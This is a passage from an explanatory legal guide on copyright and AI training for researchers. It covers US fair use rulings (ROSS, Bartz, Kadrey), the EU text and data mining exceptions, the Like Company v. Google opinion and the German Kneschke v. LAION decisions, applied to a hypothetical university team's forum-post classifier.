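The example team copies whole works, pairs them with labels and trains a model whose users never see the text. ROSS did the same and lost. However, the team's model has a different purpose. The team sells nothing, and people can't use its classifier to debate parking.

The team can also make a stronger case that it needs to copy the posts, because it can't study how people argue on this forum without them. If it only wants a general-purpose classifier for persuasive writing, a poster's lawyer could ask why it didn't use openly licensed text.

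Researchers come closer to ROSS's legal position when they copy somebody else's annotations. Suppose a lab scrapes 20,000 verdicts from a fact-checking website, trains a model to check claims and offers it to the public. The lab has used the site's editorial work to build a tool that serves the same purpose. Its nonprofit status would help under factor one, but a free tool could draw readers away from the site as effectively as a paid one. The lab would be much safer if it only studied how fact-checkers word their verdicts. TechSpot's reporter draws a similar contrast between ROSS's product and internal research, though the court didn't rule on internal research.

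ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying. A lab that hires an annotation company should expect to be held responsible for what that company copies. Brinsa describes a footnote about ROSS staff who tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials or hid whom they worked for. The court said this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A doctoral student who opens an account under a false name would give an opponent the same argument.

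### How far does the Ross ruling reach?

The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. After the ruling, the group published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Some of those defendants do have reason to worry, because the court considered the purpose of the finished product and not only the training. Another court could do the same with an image generator that was trained on a stock-photo library and now competes with the library for customers.

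But the title overstates what the court decided. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had told the court that its dispute differed from others about AI training, as Hughes (2025) reported in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. A court would also find it harder to say that a general chatbot serves the same purpose as any particular book, because a chatbot has so many uses.

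Research advocates, including library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Internet Archive, supported ROSS in the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice.

Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force here, because a headnote has to state a legal point briefly and accurately. But Bibas selected the 2,243 headnotes partly because the questions copied from them were worded so differently from the opinions. Each point could evidently be made in at least two ways, though that may still be few enough for merger to apply.

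The Third Circuit's ruling could weaken fair use if later courts describe the purpose of a use too vaguely, because almost any two uses can be made to look alike that way. For example, "helping people understand arguments" could describe both the forum and a study of it. The Third Circuit didn't need such a vague description, because ROSS's advertisements, prices and customers were evidence of direct competition.

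Five months earlier, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a case that didn't involve AI, the same court held that a for-profit company was likely to succeed with a fair use defence for publishing technical standards that governments had incorporated into law. The law firm Reed Smith reports that three of the four fair use factors favoured the company and the fourth didn't clearly favour either side. Commercial use alone evidently doesn't decide a fair use case in the Third Circuit, and a noncommercial project starts from a better position.

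The Ross ruling may not be final. The court's clerk gave ROSS until 3 November 2026 to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). ROSS then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every step, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. It had also announced plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). A decision to rehear the case would normally vacate the panel's opinion. Otherwise the opinion binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so it matters most directly to universities there, such as Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

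### Where Bartz and Kadrey disagree

Two trial judges in California ruled on generative models in June 2025, within days of each other. Neither decision binds other courts.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought millions of printed ones, which it cut from their bindings and scanned. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He held that training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. But he rejected the fair use defense for the pirated copies in Anthropic's permanent library, which the company kept whether or not it trained on them.

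In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also considered the training highly transformative, and he ruled for Meta. He said this was because these authors had argued their case badly, and he thought that companies in Meta's position would often lose.

Chhabria's reason was market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can help people produce vast numbers of new ones, which may take sales from human authors even if they copy no sentences from earlier books. The plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence that this was happening. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because a child can't produce enough books to flood a market.

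Judges Alsup and Chhabria also treated piracy differently. Alsup regarded building a pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for, so the pirated source was relevant but not decisive. Both refused to count lost fees for AI training licences as market harm.

Briefly's *Training Data on Trial* summarises the 2025 decisions as distinguishing copying that reproduces a work's market function from copying that uses the work as data. This distinction fits *Ross* well but *Kadrey* less well, because under Chhabria's theory a company could use books purely as data and still harm the market for them.

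Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for those works would have been about $72 billion. The settlement sets no precedent on fair use, but it shows that pirated sources can be expensive even for a company whose training is ruled fair use.

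| | Ross | Bartz | Kadrey | The example team's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competes with the works | Yes, directly | Not in Alsup's view | Possibly, but the authors lacked evidence | No |
| Pirated source | No | Yes, for some copies | Yes | No |
| Outputs reproduce the works | No | The authors didn't allege it | Only short fragments | No |
| Result | Not fair use | Training fair, pirated library not | Fair use on this evidence | Probably fair use |

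An academic lab can have pirated books without ever visiting a pirate site. One of Anthropic's sources was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that was also part of the Pile, a dataset many researchers used to train language models. A lab that still has an old copy of the Pile may be storing those books. Deleting them is easy, and keeping them for possible later use looks uncomfortably similar to what Anthropic did with its permanent library.

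### The Copyright Office on noncommercial research

The US Copyright Office addressed research more directly than any of these judges. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The Office considered noncommercial research or analysis likely to be fair use if the outputs can't reproduce parts of the works. At the other extreme, it considered fair use unlikely when someone copies from pirate sources to generate competing content and licences are reasonably available.

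The example team's classifier meets both of the Office's conditions for research. Courts don't have to follow the Office's view, but the team could cite it and point out that the Office isn't hostile to copyright owners. For instance, the Office accepted the market dilution theory weeks before Chhabria did.

A university project isn't automatically noncommercial, because the term describes the use. A lab that trains a model for a corporate sponsor's product would have trouble claiming the Office's support. A company that later builds a product from the team's dataset would need its own fair use defence.

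### Why a generative model is riskier than a classifier

Suppose the team uses the same 100,000 posts to train a second model that writes persuasive posts, then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it). The downloading, storage and cleaning are the same as before, but the fair use argument is weaker because the second model can write posts.

The classifier can't output the parking post, but the writing model might have memorised it and could repeat it when a user types the opening words. In Kadrey, it helped Meta that the plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. A similar finding would help less with a 300-word post, because 50 words would be a sixth of it.

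The writing model's output could also compete with the writing it was trained on. Forum posters have a weak market dilution argument because they don't sell their posts, but newspaper columnists have a strong one. If the team had trained the model on opinion columns, its output could replace some of them. A classifier that labels columns as persuasive can't replace any, however many it processes.

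Publishing the weights adds a further risk. The Copyright Office thinks weights can count as copies of works that a model has memorised. If a court agreed, the team would be distributing those works as well as reproducing them. Nonprofit educational institutions have some protection from statutory damages, but it covers reproduction and might not extend to distribution. Publishing the weights would also end the team's control over what the model is used for. A marketing company, for example, could use it to write advertisements.

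Many research classifiers now fall between these two cases because they are general language models fine-tuned on labelled posts. A team that uses such a model only to sort posts can make the same fair use arguments as it could for any other classifier. If the team publishes the full weights, other people may be able to use the model to generate text. The team can reduce the risk of the model reproducing its training posts by removing duplicates before training, since models memorise repeated text more readily. It can also test for memorisation by prompting the model with the openings of a few thousand posts and checking whether it completes them. If it does, the team can publish its results without releasing the weights.

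## What do the EU's text and data mining exceptions allow researchers to do?

The German university in the example team is in a stronger position than its US partner because EU law has a written exception for research like this, so it doesn't have to persuade a judge that its copying was fair. If it meets a few conditions, it may download, clean and store the 100,000 posts and train the classifier on them, even if the posters and the forum object, but it may not publish the posts.

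The research exception is Article 3 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 4 contains a broader exception that anyone can use, including companies, unless the rightholder has opted out. The European Commission originally proposed only the research exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, the broader one began as a Dutch proposal during negotiations between governments. It was going to be optional for member states until the European Parliament made it mandatory.

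Both articles apply to text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training the classifier fits this definition because the software looks for correlations between the posts' wording and the annotators' labels.

| | Article 3 exception | Article 4 exception |
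|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose of the mining | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Access | Lawful access | Lawful access |
| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes, by machine-readable means for online content |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as scientific research requires, including checks on the results | As long as the mining requires |
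| Security | An appropriate level | No specific rule |
| Covers computer programs? | No | Yes |
| Permits publishing the copies? | No | No |

Both exceptions apply to the database right as well as to copyright, so the team can extract a substantial part of the forum's database for its research even if a European company invested heavily in building it. The exceptions also cover the right that the directive gives news publishers over online uses of their publications, which could matter for newspaper articles pasted into threads.

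Article 3 doesn't cover software. Unlike Article 4, it doesn't limit rights under the EU's directive on computer programs. A university lab that scrapes source code would therefore have to rely on Article 4 and check for opt-outs, unless the code's licence already permits the copying.

### Who counts as a research organisation?

A research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, give hospitals that carry out research as an example and include the humanities in "scientific research".

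The Article 3 exception extends to people attached to a research organisation, so a doctoral student can rely on it for her university work but probably not for a side business. An independent scholar without such an attachment can generally rely only on Article 4, although national law can be more generous.

The directive excludes a research organisation from Article 3 if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. For example, a research institute can't use Article 3 if a carmaker owns 60% of it and sees its findings six months before anyone else. But if the carmaker only pays for one project at a state university and gets an early look at the results, the university keeps its status because the carmaker doesn't control it.

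The recitals describe decisive influence as structural control, such as a shareholder or member might have. They are slightly stricter than the definition because they refer to control that "could result in" preferential access, even if the company has not used it. An institute with a corporate majority owner would be wise to put equal access to its results in writing.

Under the recitals, the exception otherwise remains available for public-private partnerships, and research organisations can rely on private partners to carry out the mining, including with the partners' own tools. So a cloud company could run the German team's scraper, and an annotation firm could presumably label the posts. But if a startup in the partnership keeps the posts to build a product, the startup needs its own legal ground, which would usually be Article 4.

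### What is lawful access?

Article 3 covers only works to which the researchers have lawful access. Under the recitals, this includes access through a subscription, an open access policy or other lawful means, and "should also cover access to content that is freely available online". The example forum is open to anyone without an account, so it normally satisfies this condition.

The forum's terms forbid scraping, but this probably does not make a research organisation's access unlawful, though the forum's lawyers might argue that it does. The recital refers to free availability and does not add that the site must permit scraping. Article 7 of the directive also makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict Article 3. If a ban in the terms could remove lawful access, a website could get around Article 7 by rewording its contract.

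For subscription content, lawful access depends on who holds the subscription. A university's staff can mine the journals it pays for. If a staff member lends a password to a friend at another institution, the friend doesn't gain lawful access.

The lawful access condition leaves publishers with a lot of power over research. Article 3 stops a publisher from forbidding mining by a university that already has access, but it doesn't oblige the publisher to grant access or limit the price. A publisher that expects a university to mine its archive can refuse to sell it a subscription or charge more for one, which would hurt poorer universities most. The higher price may in effect let the publisher recover what the directive stops it from charging for mining.

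If forums respond to scraping by charging for access to their archives, the right to mine whatever one can already lawfully read becomes less valuable to researchers. Twitter's data became too expensive for many academics in 2023 without any change in copyright law. Publishers can reply that they have always set the price of reading, and that an exception to copyright was never meant to give researchers free subscriptions. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't address the loss of access for research.

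Rightholders may also protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, for example by checking users' identities, but the measures must not go further than that purpose requires. A forum could reasonably slow down a scraper that overloads its server, but it would have trouble justifying a limit of 30 posts a day, because the team would then need about nine years to collect its data.

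### How does an opt-out work?

Opt-outs matter for anyone who has to use Article 4, because the exception applies only if the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner (Article 4(3)). Under the recitals, a reservation for content that is publicly available online is appropriate only if it is made by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions.

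This wording was hard to apply to terms and conditions, which are usually written in ordinary prose. In 2019, a typical scraper could download a sentence such as "we reserve all text and data mining rights" but could not act on it. The wording could be read as requiring a reservation in a standard code that simple programs can follow, or as allowing prose if software can now understand it.

It is also unclear who may opt out on behalf of a forum's users. Article 4 lets rightholders opt out, and the copyright in posts usually belongs to the people who wrote them. The forum can reserve its own database right, if it has one. Whether it can reserve its users' copyright probably depends on whether they authorised it to do so, perhaps in the terms of use. If they did, a startup that scraped the forum despite an opt-out could infringe their copyright.

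None of this affects the German university as long as it stays within Article 3, which gives rightholders no opt-out. Under the recitals, member states should not make researchers pay compensation, because the harm from scientific mining should be minimal. A university can also use Article 4, but it must then respect opt-outs like anyone else.

### Why the exceptions don't cover publishing

Articles 3 and 4 permit "reproductions and extractions", which covers all the copying in the example project up to release. Release also involves making the posts available to the public, which neither article mentions.

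The legislature deliberately left online sharing out of the text and data mining exceptions, since it permitted such sharing elsewhere in the same directive. Article 8 expressly lets cultural heritage institutions "make available" works that are no longer sold, and Article 5 limits both the reproduction right and the making-available right so that schools can use works in online teaching.

Researchers must store copies made under Article 3 with an appropriate level of security. A folder of posts that anyone can download probably doesn't meet that requirement. The recitals also allow member states to appoint trusted bodies to hold the copies. A university relying on Article 3 can keep its copy after the paper comes out, in case somebody questions the results. A startup using Article 4 has to delete its copy once it no longer needs it for mining.

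#### Sharing with colleagues in Germany and France

Research teams often need to share data without publishing it, such as for joint research or peer review. The directive leaves this sharing to an older exception for scientific research that member states don't have to adopt, so whether it is allowed depends on the country.

Section 60d of the German Copyright Act lets research organisations with no commercial purpose give a defined group of people access to their copies for joint research, and give individual third parties access to check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint research or quality check is finished. The German half of the team could therefore give its US colleagues access to the posts while they work together, and let a peer reviewer inspect them.

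The German rule wouldn't allow an open download. It probably wouldn't allow a repository that admits any researcher who signs a form either, because those researchers would be working on their own projects. A reviewer who wants to verify the classifier's accuracy has a much better case than a lab that wants to train a new classifier.

Section 60d also covers more researchers than the directive does. It includes individual researchers who pursue no commercial purpose, even if they have no university post.

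France is stricter than Germany about sharing copies. Article L122-5-3 of the French Intellectual Property Code lets research organisations make digital copies for mining, store them securely and have others do the mining on their behalf. It has no equivalent of Germany's permission to share copies within a research group. France's separate research exception covers extracts, but the team needs whole posts. In a joint project between a French and a German university, the simplest solution may be for each to scrape its own copy.

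### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) may soon decide whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In March 2025, a Hungarian court referred to it a dispute between Google and Like Company, which runs several news portals (CJEU, *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*, 2025).

The publisher Like Company complained about Gemini, Google's chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer included details that were not in the article, including the dimensions of a pool. The company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the directive rather than claiming copyright in its articles. It says Google infringed that right both by training Gemini's models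 and through the chatbot's answers.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the Court decline to answer the two questions about training because they are hypothetical. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a decision to the Court before the judges deliberate. The CJEU's press release about the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which in his view does not include training.

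He answered the training questions anyway, in case the Court disagreed with him, and warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

#### Why training would fall under Article 4

Szpunar accepts that training on protected works involves reproducing them, so a developer in the EU needs permission or an exception. But he concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that it normally provides the exception.

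The EU's definition of text and data mining supports the view that it includes training language models. The definition covers "any" automated analytical technique and doesn't limit what the miner may do with the resulting information. Its first example of that information is patterns, and a language model learns statistical patterns from text. The EU's AI Act also supports this view, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training.

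The opinion concerns Article 4, but it would also help universities. Articles 3 and 4 use the same definition of text and data mining, so if training counts as mining when a company does it, it should also count when a university does it for scientific research. The university would then have the advantages of Article 3, including that rightsholders cannot opt out.

#### His conditions on access and opt-outs

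A developer needs lawful access. According to *EuGH-Gutachten*, a summary of the opinion by the German technology writer Cornelißen (2026), this means avoiding obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and not circumventing technical protection measures. Some of the 100,000 scraped forum posts will contain newspaper articles pasted in without permission, but that doesn't make an ordinary discussion forum an obviously illegal source. The team would be in a much worse position if it scraped a site that existed to share pirated books.

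Cornelißen also reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, as a suitable way to opt out. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

On this approach, more opt-outs could become effective as software gets better at interpreting text. A reservation in ordinary English that a typical scraper would have missed in 2019 might bind a developer whose crawler uses a language model in 2026. The position of an independent researcher whose 40-line script can't interpret prose is less clear. A court would probably be unsympathetic if the best available crawlers could read the terms, so researchers who depend on Article 4 should read them themselves.

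According to Rijo, Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse articles that anybody can read. He advised that a chatbot can infringe the publishers' right if it bypasses a paywall or a block on bots to get an article, or if its answer copies the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to reuse, and he didn't think the dolphin summary met this test.

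#### The three-step test

Article 7 of the directive also subjects both mining exceptions to the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions in EU law. Under the test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Szpunar considered each step and found no reason to exclude training from Article 4.

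Some scholars disagree. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an analysis of the case, argues that applying the exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test because a model's outputs can substitute for the works it was trained on, which affects their normal exploitation. This argument resembles Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory in the Meta case. It is a serious objection to treating every generative model alike, but it has little force against the example classifier, which only outputs yes or no.

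The legal scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the economics of Szpunar's opinion. He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain. If he is right, an opt-out may protect publishers less than it appears to, because a right to refuse is little use to a publisher that can't afford to exercise it. That might be a reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that Szpunar misread the definition of text and data mining.

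#### Training outside the EU

Szpunar also considers whether EU copyright law can protect authors against training outside the EU. Because copyright is territorial, a German author can't normally use German law to stop the US half of the team from downloading posts to a server in the United States. The team can't rely on Article 3 for those downloads either.

The AI Act is meant to reduce the incentive to train models outside the EU. Under its recitals, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect opt-outs, wherever the training took place. This is a regulatory duty on the provider and does not itself give authors a claim for copyright infringement. A university that trains a small classifier in the United States and never offers a general-purpose model in Europe has little reason to worry about this duty.

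The location of the server can matter more than the nationality of the researchers. If the US team rented a server in Frankfurt and stored the posts there, German law would govern that copying. The US university might then itself be able to rely on Article 3, because the definition of a research organisation doesn't require a base in the EU.

#### Has the Court decided?

The opinion doesn't bind the Court. The judges began deliberating in November 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed yet, because *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) was still discussing the opinion as the main development on 23 November. The Court often follows its Advocates General, but here that could mean ruling the training questions inadmissible without answering them. Szpunar's views on training would then remain persuasive advice that no judge has adopted.

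A narrow judgment would have some merit, because a dispute about one chatbot's answer, with no evidence about what went into the model, is a poor basis for deciding how every developer and university in Europe may train models. Before the opinion, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious.

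### Should the directive change?

The directive required the European Commission to review it, but not before 7 June 2026. That review is now under way, so Articles 3 and 4 could change even if the Court agrees with Szpunar.

ALLEA (2026), a federation of 61 academies of sciences and humanities from 40 countries, responded in July 2026 with a statement defending Article 3. It mainly worries that lawmakers who want to restrict generative AI will accidentally restrict ordinary research. Many researchers mine text without building chatbots. For example, a historian might search millions of digitised newspaper pages for changes in public debate, and a medical researcher might look for links between biomarkers and disease in thousands of journal articles. If researchers had to negotiate licences for every project, smaller institutions would find it hardest to pay.

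ALLEA also wants Article 3 to cover everyone who does genuine scientific research, including unaffiliated scholars, citizen scientists and investigative journalists. Germany already covers non-commercial individual researchers, so the proposal has a partial precedent. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because a person's claim to be doing research is harder to verify than a university post.

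The case for protecting research mining is strong, but ALLEA's distinction is harder to apply to machine learning. ALLEA describes typical research mining as work, such as classifying documents, that doesn't aim to create a new AI model. But the example team creates a model in order to classify posts. A computational linguist who trains a small generative model to study how such models learn is also doing science, and might lose Article 3's protection if lawmakers excluded all generative training. An exclusion based on commercial release would probably affect fewer scientists than one based on the type of model.

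Press publishers, whose position Szpunar summarises, object that AI companies scrape their articles without permission or payment and then offer summaries that may replace the originals. Many authors' and publishers' groups would rather developers had to ask first or pay. The current opt-out puts the work on rightholders, who have to know that mining is happening and reserve their rights in machine-readable form. It is also hard to check whether a developer has complied, and opting out after training doesn't remove anything from the finished model.

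Some of these arguments also apply to Article 3. Lawmakers denied rightholders compensation because they expected scientific mining to cause minimal harm. That expectation is less reliable if a university builds a large dataset or model under the research exception and a company then uses it commercially. The rightholder cannot opt out of the university's copying and may have difficulty tracing what the company received.

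The existing rules partly prevent this. Article 3 doesn't let the university give its copies to the company, and the company needs its own legal ground if it copies the works again. The rules are weaker for models, because a company can use a model's published weights without copying the original posts. Lawmakers could set conditions on commercial use of models trained under Article 3. This would address the rightholders' strongest argument without making the historian or the example team ask permission to analyse text they can already read.

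## What did the German courts decide about LAION's dataset of image links?

Rightholders' worry that companies will benefit from research copying has already reached the German courts. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, a photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit association that had published a table of links to 5.85 billion images and their captions. Two courts in Hamburg ruled for LAION, and the photographer appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The lawsuit was about the images LAION had downloaded to make the table. The published table contained no images, much as the example team might publish links and labels without the posts.

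### How LAION built the dataset

The most detailed account is in the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment of 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). LAION's founders met to set up the association in July 2021, and it built the dataset, LAION-5B, later that year. LAION started with a list of image addresses and descriptions from Common Crawl, a US foundation that has been building a database of web content since 2008.

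LAION's program downloaded the image at each address, and other software checked whether the image matched its description. LAION dropped the pairs that didn't match well enough and copied the remaining addresses and descriptions into a new table, which it published free of charge.

One of the images LAION downloaded was a watermarked preview that the stock agency Bigstock showed to visitors. The photograph was by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer who sold licences through the agency. Since at least January 2021, the agency had told visitors on a page of its site not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access its content, and had given scraping as an example.

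Kneschke asked for an injunction to stop LAION from copying his photograph to create AI training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

### Why publishing only links didn't settle the case

Kneschke complained only about the download, so neither court had to decide whether publishing a link to his photograph infringed his rights. LAION accepted that the download was a reproduction but argued that German law allowed it because the copy was temporary.

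The defence for temporary copies covers a copy that is transient or incidental, forms an essential part of a technical process and has no independent economic significance. LAION said that its software had automatically deleted the images after brief use. Kneschke disputed that they had been deleted.

The Regional Court held that the copy was not transient, because LAION had not said how long it kept the files and had deliberately programmed the deletion. The second reason is odd, because somebody has to program every automatic deletion, and the test the court was applying, from the European Court of Justice's *Infopaq* decision, is whether the process deletes the copy without a person stepping in. The missing storage time is a better reason. The Regional Court also held that the copy was not incidental, because LAION had deliberately fetched the file to analyse it.

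Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed at the Federal Court of Justice's hearing on 3 September 2026 that the download was a reproduction, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*.

Releasing only links therefore doesn't make the copying done to build a dataset lawful. Suppose the example team labels its 100,000 posts, deletes the text and publishes only the addresses and labels. It still needs a legal ground for having copied the posts. If it had none, a poster could complain about the original download even though the team never shared her post.

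### Why compiling the dataset counted as research

LAION won in the Regional Court under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements the Article 3 exception for scientific research. Rightholders can't opt out of that exception, so the agency's ban on bots didn't stop LAION from relying on it. heise's *AI Training* reports that the appeal judges later confirmed this.

Kneschke argued that LAION didn't do research. Its statutes described its purpose as promoting research, which he distinguished from carrying it out. He also questioned what was scientific about collecting links for other people to use. LAION replied that it trained its own models and had published a paper about the dataset in 2022, which other academic works had cited 1,403 times by April 2024.

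The Regional Court defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. Researchers often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions, so under this definition collecting data counts as research if it is aimed at later findings, even if those findings never come. For the court, it was enough that LAION had released the dataset free of charge, which made it available to people who study neural networks. It didn't matter whether LAION also trained its own models.

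LAION also had to show that its purpose was non-commercial. The court judged this by the activity itself, regardless of how the institution was funded. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *German regional court landgericht of Hamburg paves the way* (2024) lists this among the main holdings. LAION gave the dataset away, and there was no sign that it was developing a paid product of its own.

The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court regarded the creation of the dataset as applied research because LAION's work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the court also classed LAION as one of the "other institutions" that the German exception covers alongside universities and research institutes.

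This reasoning favours the example team. Its scraping, cleaning and labelling would count as research even before it trained anything, and even if the classifier turned out to be useless.

The Regional Court's interpretation seems too generous, though. If releasing a dataset for free is enough to show a research purpose, almost anyone who gives one away could claim to be doing scientific research. CEPIC's *AI and Copyright* (2026) calls the exemption controversial. This is unsurprising because CEPIC represents picture agencies, but the complaint has substance. The directive requires a research organisation to have research as its primary goal, and an association that mainly prepares data for other people's research fits that definition less clearly than a university does. The Higher Regional Court's requirement that others can check the method at least excludes anyone who uploads scraped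 links without documenting where they came from.

### Why the appeal court also applied the general exception

The Regional Court had left open whether LAION could also rely on section 44b, the German version of the Article 4 exception. The Higher Regional Court held that it could, and Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* therefore describes the appeal ruling as going "significantly further".

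The exception applies only to text and data mining, so the court had to decide whether comparing an image with its caption was mining. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the judges treated the match as a "correlation", one of the kinds of information named in the statutory definition. In their view, the word covers any mutual relationship between things. Even if it didn't, the match would still qualify, because it is information obtained by automated analysis and the definition's list is not exhaustive.

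LAION easily met the requirement of lawful access because, as the Regional Court had pointed out, it downloaded the free preview and not the full image that the agency sold.

Kneschke's lawyer disputed the finding on mining at the hearing in September 2026. He argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute favours LAION because it covers the automated analysis of "one or more" works. The directive's definition doesn't contain those words, which may be why Kneschke's lawyer still thought the point worth arguing. But LAION's software made the same comparison billions of times. Most data cleaning also handles each item separately, so it would be strange if that stopped a project from counting as mining.

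#### Building a dataset and training on it

Both Hamburg courts judged LAION's download without asking whether it was lawful to train a model on the dataset or to generate images with that model. The Regional Court distinguished these two stages from building the dataset, which is the stage the download belonged to.

Other authorities disagree about whether the general exception covers training. A Munich court held in November 2025 that it covers copying to build training data but not copying during the training of a language model, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). Advocate General Szpunar has since concluded that Article 4 normally covers training. LAION would win on either view, but a company that trained a model on its dataset might not.

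Kneschke objected to separating the stages. He argued that training generative AI on large numbers of protected works lets it produce free content that competes with the works' creators, so the exception fails the three-step test. The Regional Court replied that nobody building a dataset can foresee what a later model will generate. This reply is not very convincing, because the court itself accepted that people who build a training dataset may already intend it for generative AI.

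Its other, stronger reply is that almost anything learned by mining could someday help train a model that competes with authors. If that possibility alone made the mining unlawful, the exception would permit almost nothing.

The Higher Regional Court also found that LAION passed the three-step test. According to CMS, the court reasoned that the download was a purely internal process, that LAION was non-commercial and needed the copy for the comparison, and that Kneschke's side could have prevented the use with a valid opt-out. CMS warns that the result could change if a dataset stored the works permanently or served purely commercial ends. Publishing only links may therefore have helped LAION on this point, even though the download still counted as a reproduction.

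### Was the ban on bots a valid opt-out?

Under the general exception, LAION could copy the photograph only if the agency's ban was not a valid opt-out. The ban was an ordinary English sentence, and the two courts disagreed about whether it was machine-readable, as a valid opt-out had to be.

The courts largely agreed that Kneschke could rely on the agency's opt-out wording. The Regional Court noted that he had given the agency a non-exclusive licence with a right to sublicense, which was probably enough for the agency to opt out and for him to benefit. Forums often hold the same kind of licence, so this partly answers whether a forum can opt out for its users. But the court stressed that the agency was selling licences on Kneschke's behalf and decided who received one. Forums don't usually sell individual posts for their authors, so the comparison is limited.

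The Regional Court was inclined to accept an opt-out written in plain language as machine-readable, though it acknowledged that most legal scholars disagreed. It relied on the EU's AI Act, under which developers of general-purpose models are expected to find opt-outs using state-of-the-art technology, including AI that understands ordinary text. The judges thought it inconsistent to let companies use the exception to build ever better language models without requiring them to use existing models to read an opt-out.

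A scholar had objected that this was circular, because a program that uses AI to search for an opt-out is already mining the page. The court answered that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a crawler can check a page while making only fleeting copies.

The Higher Regional Court rejected the opt-out. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation, not just detect its words. The agency's ban appeared in its terms and in the site's source code, so a program could have fetched it. But Kneschke hadn't shown that software available in the second half of 2021 could have interpreted it as an instruction to leave the images alone. According to CMS, the court observed that generative AI systems with that ability only came out at the end of 2022.

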